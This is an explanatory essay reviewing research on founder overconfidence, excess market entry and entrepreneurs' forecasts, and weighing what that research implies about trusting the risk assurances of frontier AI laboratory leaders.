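# Founder Overconfidence and Excess Entry as Evidence about the Leaders of AI Laboratories

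## What founder overconfidence means and how it bears on AI laboratories

Founder overconfidence is the tendency of people who start companies to rate their chances, abilities or knowledge higher than the facts support. Economists and psychologists study it partly to explain excess entry, in which more competitors enter a market than it can profitably support. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists business failures among the things researchers have tried to explain by overconfidence, along with wars, strikes, lawsuits and stock-market bubbles.

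Frontier AI laboratories are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and founders still run several of them. The leaders of these laboratories speak publicly about how dangerous the technology is and how well they can manage it, and outsiders can check little of what they say. If founders as a group misjudge their own ventures, listeners might reasonably discount these leaders' assurances about risk. But most founder studies concern beliefs about one's own commercial success, while the question about AI concerns harm to everyone. Applying the studies to AI risk therefore takes several steps, and some are easy to miss because people use "overconfidence" for several different errors.

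### The vocabulary

Moore and Healy distinguish three of these errors. Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly, as when a student thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly but got only three. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy justifies. A man is overprecise if he tells his family every morning that he will be home between 6:10 and 6:20 but most evenings arrives earlier or later than that.

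Optimism bias is expecting better outcomes than the evidence supports, whether or not they depend on one's own skill. A couple who book an outdoor wedding in a rainy month and count on sunshine show this bias without overrating their own abilities. The illusion of control is believing that one has more influence over an outcome than one does, as when a gambler throws the dice gently to get a low number.

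A forecast can take an inside view, based on the particulars of one case, or an outside view, based on the record of similar cases. A homeowner planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when she adds up the days for plumbing, tiling and painting, and the outside view when she asks six neighbours how long their kitchens took. People who judge a venture by its own details and ignore how similar ventures turned out commit reference-class neglect.

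### One error without another

Moore and Healy measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in one experiment. They gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy, some moderately hard and some very hard, and paid them both for ranking well and for predicting scores accurately. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy defined overplacement as how far a student believed she had outscored the other person, minus how far she actually had.

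On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71 out of 10, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but underplaced themselves relative to other students by 1.36. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Across the 18 quizzes, those that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement (correlation −0.64).

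The explanation that Moore and Healy offer needs no vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's performance even less well, so they lean on what they expected beforehand. Write *m* for the score a student expected before the quiz and *y* for her impression afterwards of how she did. Her estimate of her own score is then

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

where *w* lies between zero and one and rises as her impression gets noisier. Suppose she expected 5, the quiz turned out to be brutal, and both her impression and her true score are 1. If *w* is 0.2, she puts herself at 1.8, which is an overestimate. She has less to go on about everyone else, so for them her old expectation gets more weight. At a weight of 0.5 she puts them at 3. She now believes that she did better than she did, and also that the others beat her. (The weights are invented, but any pair with the heavier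 weight on the others gives the same pattern.)

Trivia quizzes are very different from founding a company, but the pattern also appears in judgments of danger. Moore and Healy cite studies in which women greatly overestimated their chance of breast cancer yet still thought they were at less risk than other women, and in which Americans did the same with their risk of injury in a terrorist attack. A laboratory leader could likewise assign an alarming probability to AI catastrophe and still show overplacement by being too sure that his own company is the careful one.

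Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty in the experiment. When students gave a range of scores that they were about 90% confident in, the true score fell inside it 73.1% of the time. For predictions made before the quiz, the figure was 55.1%. Soll, Palley and colleagues say in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges can contain the truth as little as half the time. Overprecision doesn't favor any particular conclusion, so people who are certain that AI will kill everyone and people who are certain that it won't may both be overprecise.

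Evidence of one error therefore cannot replace evidence of another. For example, Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that drivers' belief that they are better than average does not show that overestimation led an executive into a disastrous merger.

### Four judgments a laboratory leader makes

When a laboratory leader talks about risk, at least four judgments tend to run together, and founder research reaches them unevenly.

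Founder studies directly measure only one kind of belief, a belief about whether the company will succeed. Researchers ask new owners for the odds that their business will survive, or watch people stake money on beating their rivals, and then compare those beliefs with the results. An AI founder's belief that his company will outdo its competitors is of this kind.

Predicting when a capability will arrive means forecasting the progress of a whole field. This resembles a project schedule in some ways, and people tend to underestimate how long large, complicated projects will take. But much of the relevant work happens at other companies, and founder studies do not cover it. A leader who expects very powerful AI too soon may also be more frightened as a result, so an error that looks like founder's optimism can raise his estimate of the danger.

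Whether the company's safeguards will hold depends partly on the skill of the leader's own staff, so the leader could be prone to overestimation and the illusion of control. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their control mostly when they have little of it, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. How worrying the illusion is therefore depends on how controllable the AI systems are, which is disputed.

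The probability of a catastrophe for everyone depends on rival laboratories, governments and properties of future machines that nobody understands well. Estimating it is not a self-assessment, so founder studies provide no direct evidence about how accurate a leader's estimate is. Optimism bias could still distort the estimate, and the outside view is less useful than usual because people disagree about which past events are similar.

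All four are beliefs, and what leaders say can differ from what they believe. Leaders who are raising money, hiring staff or lobbying governments may have reasons to sound calmer or more alarmed than they are. Research on overconfidence can help a listener allow for honest mistakes, but not for tactical misstatements.

### The argument in numbered premises

Someone who wants to discount the leaders' assurances on the strength of founder research needs four premises:

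1. Founders are overconfident.
2. Laboratory leaders are founders, or resemble them in the respects that matter.
3. The bias carries over from business risk to accident risk.
4. Nothing else corrects it.

If all four hold, the leaders' assurances about safety are probably biased toward optimism, and a listener should adjust for that. If any one of them fails, the founder research doesn't justify that adjustment, though the assurances might be wrong for some other reason.

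Most of the research addresses premise 1. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested it in 1999 with a market-entry experiment. They attributed the results to reference group neglect, a failure to allow for rivals who also chose to compete because they think themselves skilled. Researchers have also tested the premise outside experiments, by asking new business owners to rate their own chances and by studying inventors who carried on after an adviser told them to stop. The evidence on inventors also bears on premise 4, since good advice is one thing that might correct a founder.

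Premise 2 can be doubted for two reasons. First, the head of a frontier laboratory runs a large organisation, and the findings about people who start small firms may not apply to him. Research on overconfident chief executives tests whether they do. Second, someone who founds an AI laboratory because the technology worries him may have little in common with someone who opens a restaurant.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence. Experiments on how a sense of control lowers perceived risk come closest to testing it. Psychologists also disagree on the more basic question of whether overconfidence is a trait that a person carries from one activity to the next. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, measured the same people across domains and over time and found a stable tendency, which they call "core overconfidence",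 that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision share. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports a joint test by two research teams, who gave 942 American adults tasks in which performance was meant to be random, so that differences in skill would not affect the result. People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

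Other results give the premise less support. In a 2023 experiment, American baseball fans forecast games, solved visual puzzles and guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Overestimation on one task was only weakly correlated with overestimation on another (0.12 on average), and the same was true of overplacement (0.10). Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks (0.68), although later experiments found that different measures of people's certainty agreed poorly with one another. Excessive certainty may therefore be the error most likely to affect a founder's judgments about both business and safety, though none of these tasks put anyone in danger. Such certainty can make a person too calm or too frightened. Even a firmly established trait would only partly support premise 3. The people who are most overconfident about one thing could tend to be the most overconfident about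 another even if the whole group were too pessimistic about accidents.

Premise 4 concerns whether boards, safety staff, outside evaluators, regulators or experience correct the leaders' overconfidence. Comparing the leaders' past predictions with what happened tests both this premise and the argument's conclusion, because if something does correct these leaders, their forecasts should not be consistently too optimistic. Moore and Healy give some reason to doubt that experience alone would correct them. The students in their experiment saw the true scores after each of 18 rounds but did not get steadily better at estimating their own.

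### Critch's list of biases

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described an early version of the concern in a 2018 draft of a research agenda on AI and human survival. He imagined a team that builds an AI system so powerful that humanity cannot stop it once it is running. Without a mature science for recognising such a system, or for checking whether its aims are compatible with human survival, the team would have to rely on intuition. Critch listed biases that could distort that intuition. Many well-known findings in psychology had failed to replicate by then, so he chose biases that he thought had held up.

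Critch first discussed the illusion of control, which a meta-analysis of 53 experiments supports. He thought it extremely pertinent because a system that nobody can stop is by definition a loss of human control. He added scope insensitivity, the tendency of intuitive judgments to take little account of orders of magnitude, which he said could make people rate a catastrophe either too high or too low. Escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost fallacy, might keep a team working on a dangerous design after it should have switched to a safer one, and he noted that software teams seem prone to this. The mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things as they grow familiar with them, might lead developers to trust a system because they had worked with it for so long.

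Optimism bias, the last item on the list, fits least well. Critch defined it as people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers of cancer, divorce or a car accident. Because this belief is a comparison with others, it is closer to overplacement than to optimism bias in the broader sense. The breast-cancer findings show that people can feel safer than their peers while overestimating their own risk. The comparison also makes little sense for an event that would kill everyone, since no developer would be safer than his peers. It is still somewhat relevant to a narrower belief that Critch also mentioned, a developer's belief that his own system is safer than other people's.

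Critch later published the passage separately because a prospective co-author, concerned that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology, had asked him to take it out of the agenda. The list omits motivated reasoning, the habit of reaching conclusions that suit one's interests, which seems at least as serious a worry for people with fortunes tied up in a company. Critch inferred from findings about people in general that AI developers share the same weaknesses. That is a fair presumption, but he did not measure any AI developers, so a listener cannot use the list to work out whether a leader who puts the risk at one in a hundred should have said one in ninety or one in three.

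## The 1999 market-entry experiment and its failed replication

Company records rarely show whether a founder was overconfident. The owner of a restaurant that closes within a year may have overrated her cooking, but she may also have known that the odds were poor and gambled on a large payoff, or planned from the start to trade for one busy season and leave. The records would look the same in all three cases. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo avoided this problem by creating a small market in a laboratory, where they could fix the number of places, announce it to everyone and see who still entered.

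### How the game works

Each session had 12 to 16 players. In every round, each player held $10 and learned the market capacity, *c*, which was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The players then decided simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The top *c* entrants shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. When *c* was 4, the winners made $20, $15, $10 and $5.

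When *E* players enter, and *E* is at least *c*, the entrants' total profit in dollars is

50 − 10 × (*E* − *c*)

Whatever the capacity, the entrants as a group break even when there are five more of them than there are places. At a capacity of four, for example, nine entrants make zero in total because the five losers lose as much as the four winners gain, while twelve entrants lose $30 in total. When the number of entrants exceeds the break-even point, there is excess entry in the plainest sense, since the entrants as a group would have done better to stay out.

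Each player completed 12 rounds in which ranks were random and 12 in which they depended on skill, measured by a set of puzzles or a trivia quiz about sports and current events. Players learned their ranks only after all the entry decisions had been made. Someone who enjoys gambling should enter too often in both kinds of round, so Camerer and Lovallo took any additional entry in the skill rounds as a sign of overconfidence.

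The entrants made an average of $16.87 per round when their ranks depended on chance, and lost an average of $1.56 when their ranks depended on skill. By the formula above, the difference amounts to nearly two extra entrants in a typical round.

The way Camerer and Lovallo recruited players made an even larger difference. They used an ordinary invitation for half of the sessions. For the others, they told volunteers beforehand that their pay would depend on their skill at trivia and that very good players might earn a considerable sum. Average profit in the skill rounds was $10.83 in the ordinary sessions but −$13.13 in the sessions where volunteers had been told about the trivia. Average profit in the chance rounds fell less, from $19.79 to $13.96.

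Camerer and Lovallo attributed the drop to reference group neglect. For example, a man who always wins the pub quiz might accept the invitation because he expects to do well. He may be right about how much he knows, but he forgets that the other participants accepted for the same reason.

They also predicted, but did not test, that this neglect grows as winners advance through successive contests. The best runner at a school joins a regional team and then a national one. The competition gets stiffer each time, but she may still compare herself with the team she has just left. If the prediction is right, it matters for the heads of AI laboratories, many of whom had succeeded in research or in earlier companies before they competed with one another.

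### Counting rivals and judging them

People can also crowd into a market because they expect few others to come. To separate this mistake from overconfidence, Camerer and Lovallo asked every player in each round to forecast the number of entrants, and paid for correct answers. A player who forecasts *F* entrants is in effect forecasting that the average entrant will make

(50 − 10 × (*F* − *c*)) / *F*

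dollars. Suppose the capacity is four. A player who expects six entrants expects them to make $5 each on average, so if eleven turn up and she loses money, she may only have miscounted. A player who expects eleven entrants expects them to lose about $1.80 each on average. If she enters all the same, she presumably thinks that she will do better than the others.

Most players forecast the number of entrants without bias, but in the skill rounds they expected to make money themselves while the other entrants lost it. Their mistake was overplacement, which means they misjudged how good their rivals would be compared with themselves. Overestimating their own scores would not have been enough to make them enter, because a player who expects to get 25 quiz answers right has no reason to enter if they expect everybody else to get 27.

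### The replication

Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran the game again with both sexes in every session, because other research had often found women to be less overconfident than men. Their first experiment had 118 participants in New Zealand, half of them women. It kept the original capacities, payoffs and kinds of invitation, but used mazes instead of the original puzzles, which the earlier paper had not described. Because men might do better at mazes and sports trivia, Danková and Servátka ran a second experiment in Brno, Czech Republic, where 112 participants competed at adding numbers in sessions of seven men and seven women.

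The table gives average total profit per round. The Czech payoffs in crowns were ten times the original payoffs in dollars, so 235 crowns corresponds to $23.50 in the original game.

| | Camerer and Lovallo | Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | Danková and Servátka, Brno |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, chance ranks | $16.87 | $29.27 | 235 crowns |
| All sessions, skill ranks | −$1.56 | $26.15 | 207 crowns |
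| Ordinary invitation, chance ranks | $19.79 | $25.21 | 260 crowns |
| Ordinary invitation, skill ranks | $10.83 | $23.75 | 210 crowns |
| Invitation mentioning skill, chance ranks | $13.96 | $33.33 | 210 crowns |
| Invitation mentioning skill, skill ranks | −$13.13 | $28.54 | 204 crowns |

Neither experiment reproduced the main findings. In both, as in the original, profits were lower with skill ranks than with chance ranks, but the gap was only about a sixth as large. If skill made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about one time in five. Danková and Servátka also analyzed the six New Zealand quiz sessions separately, because the order of capacities made the two maze sessions hard to compare. The gap in the quiz sessions was somewhat larger, at $4.31, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.084). A small effect of skill on entry is therefore still possible, but the 230 new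 participants did not show the large effect found in the original.

The self-selection result did not replicate either. In New Zealand, people who answered the invitation mentioning skill earned more as a group than the others because fewer of them entered. In Brno, the invitation had no clear effect on entry.

One possible reason is that the players had no unusually strong rivals to overlook. In both experiments, people who knew that the contest would depend on skill scored no better on the test, on average, than people who had answered the ordinary invitation. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so readers cannot tell whether the volunteers in their experiment were a stronger group.

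#### The results for men

Since the original result came mostly from men, the replication might have failed only because it included women. Danková and Servátka's data weakly support this. In New Zealand, men entered in 48% of their decisions after an invitation that mentioned skill and 45% after one that did not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.296). Women entered in 27% and 43% of theirs. The women who answered the skill invitation scored lower on the quiz than the men who did, so they had good reason to stay out more often. In Brno, men entered 56% of the time after the skill invitation and 51% after the ordinary one (p = 0.071), while women entered about half the time after either.

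The men's results went in the same direction as the original finding both times, but not by much. These percentages also combine chance rounds with skill rounds, whereas the original finding was about the difference between them. When Danková and Servátka tested that difference, they found no evidence in either experiment that ranking by skill increased men's entry more than women's.

Each comparison of men has only about 30 men per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The sessions also differed from the original all-male ones because these men played against women as well as other men. An effect confined to men would still matter here, since men lead most frontier AI laboratories, but the replication offers no firm evidence of one.

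Danková and Servátka mention other possible reasons for the different results. They ran their sessions outside the United States, about two decades later, and only with undergraduates, while two of the original sessions used MBA students. Small differences in recruitment might also have mattered. Even if one of these is the explanation, an effect that disappears under such changes is a poor basis for predicting how the head of an AI company thinks.

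### Markets that look easy and markets that look hard

Camerer and Lovallo did not vary the difficulty of the contest, but Don Moore, a co-author of the earlier quiz experiment, did so with other colleagues in several market-entry games. Too many people entered when the contest depended on an easy task, and too few when it depended on a hard one. This matches the quiz experiment, in which people overplaced themselves on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves on hard ones.

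Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then let each choose which one to compete on. The prize was $90 in one contest and $45 in the other. Within groups of 40, competitors received lottery tickets for the prize according to their rank, so those who outscored more of the other entrants had a better chance of winning.

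If people had looked only at the money, about two thirds of them should have chosen the larger prize, whichever quiz offered it. Instead, 107 of the 160 chose the easy quiz, and doubling its prize raised the share of people choosing it only from 64% to 70%. Because of this crowding, an entrant's expected winnings, given everyone's actual scores and choices, averaged $2.52 in the easy contest, against $5.09 in the hard one. Of those who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have had better prospects on the hard one.

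Participants correctly expected most people to choose the easy quiz, though their average prediction of 59% was a little low. Overestimating their own scores didn't explain the crowding either, since they guessed an average of 5.86 out of 10 on the easy quiz and actually scored 6.96. Where they thought they stood relative to others best predicted which quiz they chose to compete on.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 160 new people. This time, participants could take a 10% chance of $15 instead of competing, and half of them had to estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own choice. Only 24 people declined to compete, while 103 still entered the easy quiz and 33 entered the hard one. Estimating first made almost no difference, since 65% of those who did so chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of those who didn't.

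This last result is hard to explain by reference group neglect, because if people overcrowd a market by forgetting about their rivals, a reminder should help. Cain and colleagues conclude that people do consider the competition but underestimate it, and that better information about rivals would help more than a warning to think about them. Repetition may not help much either. In an earlier experiment by Moore and Cain, excess entry into easy contests persisted through 12 rounds with full feedback.

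Not all researchers agree that overplacement causes excess entry. Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008), in *Market Entry Decisions*, tested the overconfidence account with 96 people over 24 rounds. Cain and colleagues cite the study as suggesting that entrepreneurs overestimate their absolute performance.

Cain and colleagues also offer evidence from real industries, which they describe as more speculative. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, 118 in all, and compared the answers with records of new firms. Industries that people felt they understood had higher rates of entry, even after allowing for perceived barriers such as start-up costs. Food shops and toy shops ranked near the top for perceived ease, and mining and livestock farming near the bottom. But people may feel that they understand toy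 shops because so many open, in which case the high rate of entry would cause the perceived ease.

#### What difficulty implies for frontier AI

Building a frontier AI model looks hard to almost everyone. If the quiz results carry over, most people who could attempt it will underrate themselves relative to others and stay out, and the field will have too few entrants for its commercial size. The cost of computing would keep most of them out anyway. This research therefore gives little support to the simple claim that overconfident founders flood into AI. The claim is more plausible if insiders see the task differently. A researcher who has watched each larger model outperform the last may think the next one will be easy to build, and people tend to overrate themselves relative to others on tasks that seem easy.

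The few who enter a hard contest are the ones who think they are better at it than other people. In Cain and colleagues' experiment with the way out, the 33 people who chose the hard quiz scored an average of 2.30 out of 10 on it, compared with 1.86 for all participants. They believed they had beaten the average by 0.24 points, when they had beaten it by about 0.44. Their sense of where they stood was roughly right, and if anything modest, but they thought they had scored 5.32, more than twice their real score.

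This combination would be worrying in an AI laboratory. A leader could be right that his company is better than its rivals at making AI systems safe and still greatly overestimate how safe it can make them. Outsiders who confirmed his comparison with the rivals would have learned very little about the danger. Cain and colleagues end with the old joke that a camper chased by a hungry bear only has to outrun the other camper. In business, it is often enough to do better than rivals, but the developer of a dangerous AI system has to make it safe enough to prevent harm, however safe its rivals' systems are.

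The figures come from 33 people who took a ten-question quiz, and the experiments did not measure any AI founder's beliefs. The experiments show that people who choose a hard task can rank themselves accurately against others while severely overestimating their own performance. This is a reason to ask laboratory leaders for evidence about their safeguards rather than about their standing among competitors.

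### A taste for betting on one's own competence

Even if people do enter more readily when skill determines rank, as in the original experiment, they may do so because they prefer betting on their own knowledge to betting on chance, not because they are overconfident. In earlier research by Heath and Tversky, people who considered themselves expert in football chose to bet on football games, while people who did not preferred to bet on a random device. Nobody could state the exact odds of the football bets. People usually avoid such ambiguous bets, but seem to mind them less when the outcome depends on something they feel good at.

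Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, applied this idea to Camerer and Lovallo's result. They gave 60 students in Barcelona a test of 20 general-knowledge and logic questions, in either an easy version with two possible answers to each question or a hard version with five. Eight students then chose to leave, and the other 52 made six choices between a bet with a 50% chance of winning and a bet whose odds depended on their rank in the test. A student who had outscored 70% of the others had a 70% chance of winning the second bet, but none of the students knew their own rank. A control group faced the same six choices and learned only that the odds of the second bet were unknown.

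Students who were betting on their test rank took the ambiguous option 47% of the time, compared with 33% in the control group. Overconfidence did not seem to explain the difference. Students overestimated their scores by an average of 2.40 questions on the hard version of the test and underestimated them by 1.81 on the easy version, but the two groups were about equally willing to bet on themselves. Students who overestimated their scores more were also not reliably more willing to bet on themselves (correlation 0.17).

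The result weakens the comparison between skill and chance that Camerer and Lovallo relied on, because a competence bet may attract even someone who judges her chances correctly. But Grieco and Hogarth measured overconfidence as overestimation, while their bets paid out on relative rank. A student who took the hard version could have overestimated her score and still thought that most of her classmates had done better. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about overplacement, the error that the original game had suggested. When the researchers asked the students afterwards to estimate their standing, the answers implied an average chance of winning of 58%. This matched the true average among those who had stayed, so as a group they were not overplacing themselves.

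The students also changed their bets after learning their own scores, although a score alone does not reveal a rank. Those who found they had done worse than they thought on the hard test became much less willing to bet on themselves, and those who had taken the easy test became more willing. Grieco and Hogarth call treating one's own score as if it showed one's rank "reference group neglect", but this is a different mistake from the one Camerer and Lovallo described. It may not be wholly a mistake, since people with higher scores on a given test do rank higher, and the students' choices fitted their true odds better after they learned their scores.

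A taste for competence could matter in AI because researchers may want to build powerful systems partly for the satisfaction of doing difficult work well. A researcher with this motive might found a laboratory even while estimating its risks quite accurately. Others would then have reason to question his decision, but not his estimate of the risks.

### Honest mistakes and who acts on them

Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, offer an explanation that does not rely on overconfidence or a taste for competence. They imagine a population of potential entrepreneurs, each with a true skill *Y* and an estimate of it, *X*. The estimates contain errors but are right on average. The correlation between *X* and *Y*, *ρ*, measures how good the estimates are. A business succeeds if its owner's skill is above a threshold *y*<sub>c</sub>, which is higher in a smaller market.

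Entering costs *K*, and a successful entrant earns the amount by which her skill exceeds the threshold. Someone with the estimate *x* should therefore enter if

E[max(*Y* − *y*<sub>c</sub>, 0) | *X* = *x*] > *K*

She works out what she would earn at each level of skill she might have, weights each amount by how likely that level is given her estimate, and compares the total with the cost. This allows for error in her estimate. If skill is measured in standard deviations from the average, a person whose estimate is *x* should expect her true skill to be only *ρ* × *x*.

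Suppose that half of the population has enough skill to succeed, that *ρ* is 0.5, and that the cost of entry makes it worthwhile only for people who estimate their skill to be above the threshold. Out of 100 people, 50 will enter. About 33 of them will succeed and 17 will fail, while another 17 who would have succeeded stay out. (The example is made up, but the numbers follow from the model.) The 17 who fail are visible, and all of them overrated their skill, but nobody sees the 17 who wrongly stayed out, because they never opened a business. A researcher who interviewed the failures would conclude that founders are overconfident, although the population as a whole is not. Surveys that ask business owners for their odds of success have the same problem, because they leave out people who underrated their skill and never became owners.

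Some entrants would still fail even if none were overconfident. In the published version of *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia show that excess entry can occur even when all potential entrepreneurs are underconfident. As long as their estimates contain errors, some people without the necessary skill will still judge themselves good enough to enter.

Hogarth and Karelaia also reply directly to Camerer and Lovallo. When chance sets the ranks and there are few places, no player has any particular reason to enter, but when skill sets them, a player who knows a lot about sport does, even if she knows her own ability only imperfectly. More entry in the skill rounds may therefore be a sensible response to what players know about their own ability.

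This is a valid objection to the comparison between skill and chance, but it does not fully explain the original results. Hogarth and Karelaia count entry as excessive when someone enters who will fail. In Camerer and Lovallo's sessions of self-selected players, the entrants lost money as a group, which is a stronger result. In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, people enter only if they can expect to gain after allowing for their own errors, so entrants as a group make money even though many of them fail. An average loss of $13.13 means that the players did not allow for those errors properly, misjudged their rivals, or enjoyed competing enough to accept a loss. The loss in the self-selected sessions is therefore the original experiment's best evidence for overconfidence, but it is also the finding from which the New Zealand and Brno results differed most, since such sessions made healthy profits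 there.

People whose estimates are unbiased can still lose money if they take those estimates at face value, because the option that looks best tends to be one they have overrated. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, describes how entrepreneurs can be right on average and still too confident about the businesses they choose to enter, and traces the idea to a 1984 article by Harrison and March.

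The evidence that overconfidence explains excess entry is thus weaker than it seemed in 1999. Chwolka and Raith (2023), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, go further and call the effects of overconfidence on entry "ambiguous if not irrelevant". But someone deciding how far to trust a founder may not need to know whether the founder is biased. If only people with favourable estimates of their own skill start companies, those estimates will be too high on average, and it is reasonable to discount them even if each founder judged as honestly as he could. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimates are, which market-entry games do not measure for AI founders.

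The same reasoning might apply to judgments of danger as well as skill if the people who thought AI least dangerous chose to build it. This would resemble the unilateralist's curse, where the actor who most overestimates the value of a step decides whether it happens. But founders who entered because they were afraid of AI would not fit this pattern.

### Who bears the loss

Every entrant in Camerer and Lovallo's game risked her own $10, which she lost if she had misjudged her rank. Neither their experiment nor Danková and Servátka's included bystanders who could be harmed. A frontier AI laboratory that misjudges its safeguards could harm people who never chose to take part. The experiments tested how people judge their chances of winning money from one another, and people might judge the chance of injuring strangers more carefully, or less. A researcher could test this by making each unsuccessful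 entrant also cost a group of bystanders some money, then checking whether players became more reluctant to enter and whether they forecast the damage accurately.

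## How new business owners rate their own chances

People who open real businesses risk their savings and years of work, so they have stronger reasons to judge their chances carefully than the players in the market-entry game, who risked $10 a round. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had become business owners in 1984 or 1985. All belonged to the National Federation of Independent Business, an association of small firms. Almost two thirds had started their businesses, and most of the others had bought them. Nearly half ran shops. When they answered the survey in May 1985, the median owner had been in business for 12 months and was working at least 60 hours a week, and half had invested $20,000 or more.

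Cooper and colleagues asked each owner how likely their own business was to succeed, and how likely "any business like yours" was to succeed. Owners answered both questions on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

| Answer | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 7 out of 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 5 out of 10 or better | 95% | 78% |
| Average | 8.1 | 5.9 |

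Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so Cooper and colleagues expected objective owners to put their chances at no better than even. A third of the owners considered their success certain. Of the 939 who did so and also rated the chances of businesses like theirs, 280 thought any such business was certain to succeed too, while 308 gave such businesses an even chance or worse.

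The owners' confidence was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues found that nine characteristics earlier research had linked to success, including education, relevant experience and starting capital, together explained only 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Even after subtracting the average exaggeration, a bank would have had little help from these answers in telling strong businesses from weak ones, although owners may have known things about their businesses that the nine characteristics missed.

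### What the gap between the two answers shows

When Cooper and colleagues compared each owner's two answers, 68% had given their own business better odds than similar ones, 27% the same odds and 5% worse. Most businesses can be better than average. If seven of ten bakeries have a 70% chance of success and the other three have a 20% chance, the average is 55%, and seven owners could truthfully claim to be above it.

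The difference between the average answers, 8.1 and 5.9, is harder to explain away. If all ten bakers gave accurate odds for their own bakeries, those odds would also average 55%. So if the owners in the survey were typical of the similar businesses they had in mind, as a group they must have overrated themselves, underrated the others, or both.

The owners who answered the survey may not have been typical. A shop that closed after three months was unlikely to appear in it, so these owners had already outlasted some competitors. When asked about "any business like yours", they may have included the shops that had closed. Part of the gap between the chances they gave themselves and the chances they gave similar businesses could therefore be accurate. Cooper and colleagues also left "success" undefined. A woman who sold her shop at a profit after three years would probably say she had succeeded,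 but the earlier survival studies grouped changes of ownership with closures.

Even if the group was overconfident, the survey does not show which owners were wrong. An owner who rated their chances at 9 out of 10 may have had an excellent business. Cooper and colleagues planned to follow the firms for two more years, but they had no results to compare with the forecasts when they published.

Cooper and colleagues surveyed the owners after they had started their businesses. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and the researchers thought this might explain much of the optimism. The owners may have been less confident when they were deciding whether to start. The same problem affects anything the head of an AI laboratory says about its prospects years after founding it.

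The answers also don't show which error the owners made. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* that overestimation, overplacement and general optimism could each have produced these answers.

### Forecasts compared with results

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people expect and then waiting to see what happens. Gavin Cassar (2010) did this with Americans trying to start businesses in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*. They overestimated their chances of getting a business running, and those who succeeded overestimated its later sales and employment. People who had prepared financial projections made more inflated sales forecasts, which suggests that detailed planning can encourage an inside view.

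Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, found similar errors among people who had run businesses for years. They followed about 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. The median firm was seven years old and had two employees besides its founder. In the control group, founders overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to about 80% over a year. They were also overprecise, giving 80% confidence ranges that were 21 percentage points narrower than their results justified. Founders of older firms did little better than founders of younger ones.

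Yang and colleagues then tested two ways of reducing founders' overconfidence. They showed one group its own past forecasting errors every month. This did not reduce overconfidence, apparently because founders who could no longer forget their errors blamed them on outside events. Another group wrote down and tested hypotheses about what drove their business. Founders who put more effort into the testing overestimated less, but those who put more effort into explaining what made their business unique overestimated more, even as they became less certain of their forecasts. These results are preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that experience alone will correct founders. Founders also see their revenue every month, while nobody gets comparable feedback about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

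#### Optimism about other things

If founders are optimistic only about their own businesses, we can learn little from their record about how they judge other risks. Åstebro and colleagues review several studies that measured optimism about other things. Puri and Robinson compared how long Americans expected to live with what actuarial tables predicted, and found that more optimistic people were more likely to be entrepreneurs. Dawson and colleagues compared what British employees expected to earn with what they did earn. Among those who later became self-employed, the optimists made less money in business than the pessimists. The study measured optimism before people became self-employed, so they could not have become optimistic by justifying that choice to themselves.

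A Swedish study by Bengtsson and Ekeblom complicates this picture. It used 153 monthly surveys to compare people's forecasts for the national economy with what happened. Entrepreneurs were more optimistic than other people, but their forecasts were also more accurate. Discounting their forecasts because they came from entrepreneurs would have made them less accurate. Forecasting Swedish growth is very different from forecasting AI catastrophe, but this is one of the few comparisons of founders with other people on something outside their own lives, and it does not support discounting founders' forecasts in general.

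### Confidence and survival in 18 countries

Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2005), in *I think I can, I think I can*, used a 2001 survey of more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether respondents had the knowledge, skill and experience needed to start a business. Among entrepreneurs, 81% said yes, compared with 32% of everyone else. This difference alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, because people who run businesses ought to know more about running them.

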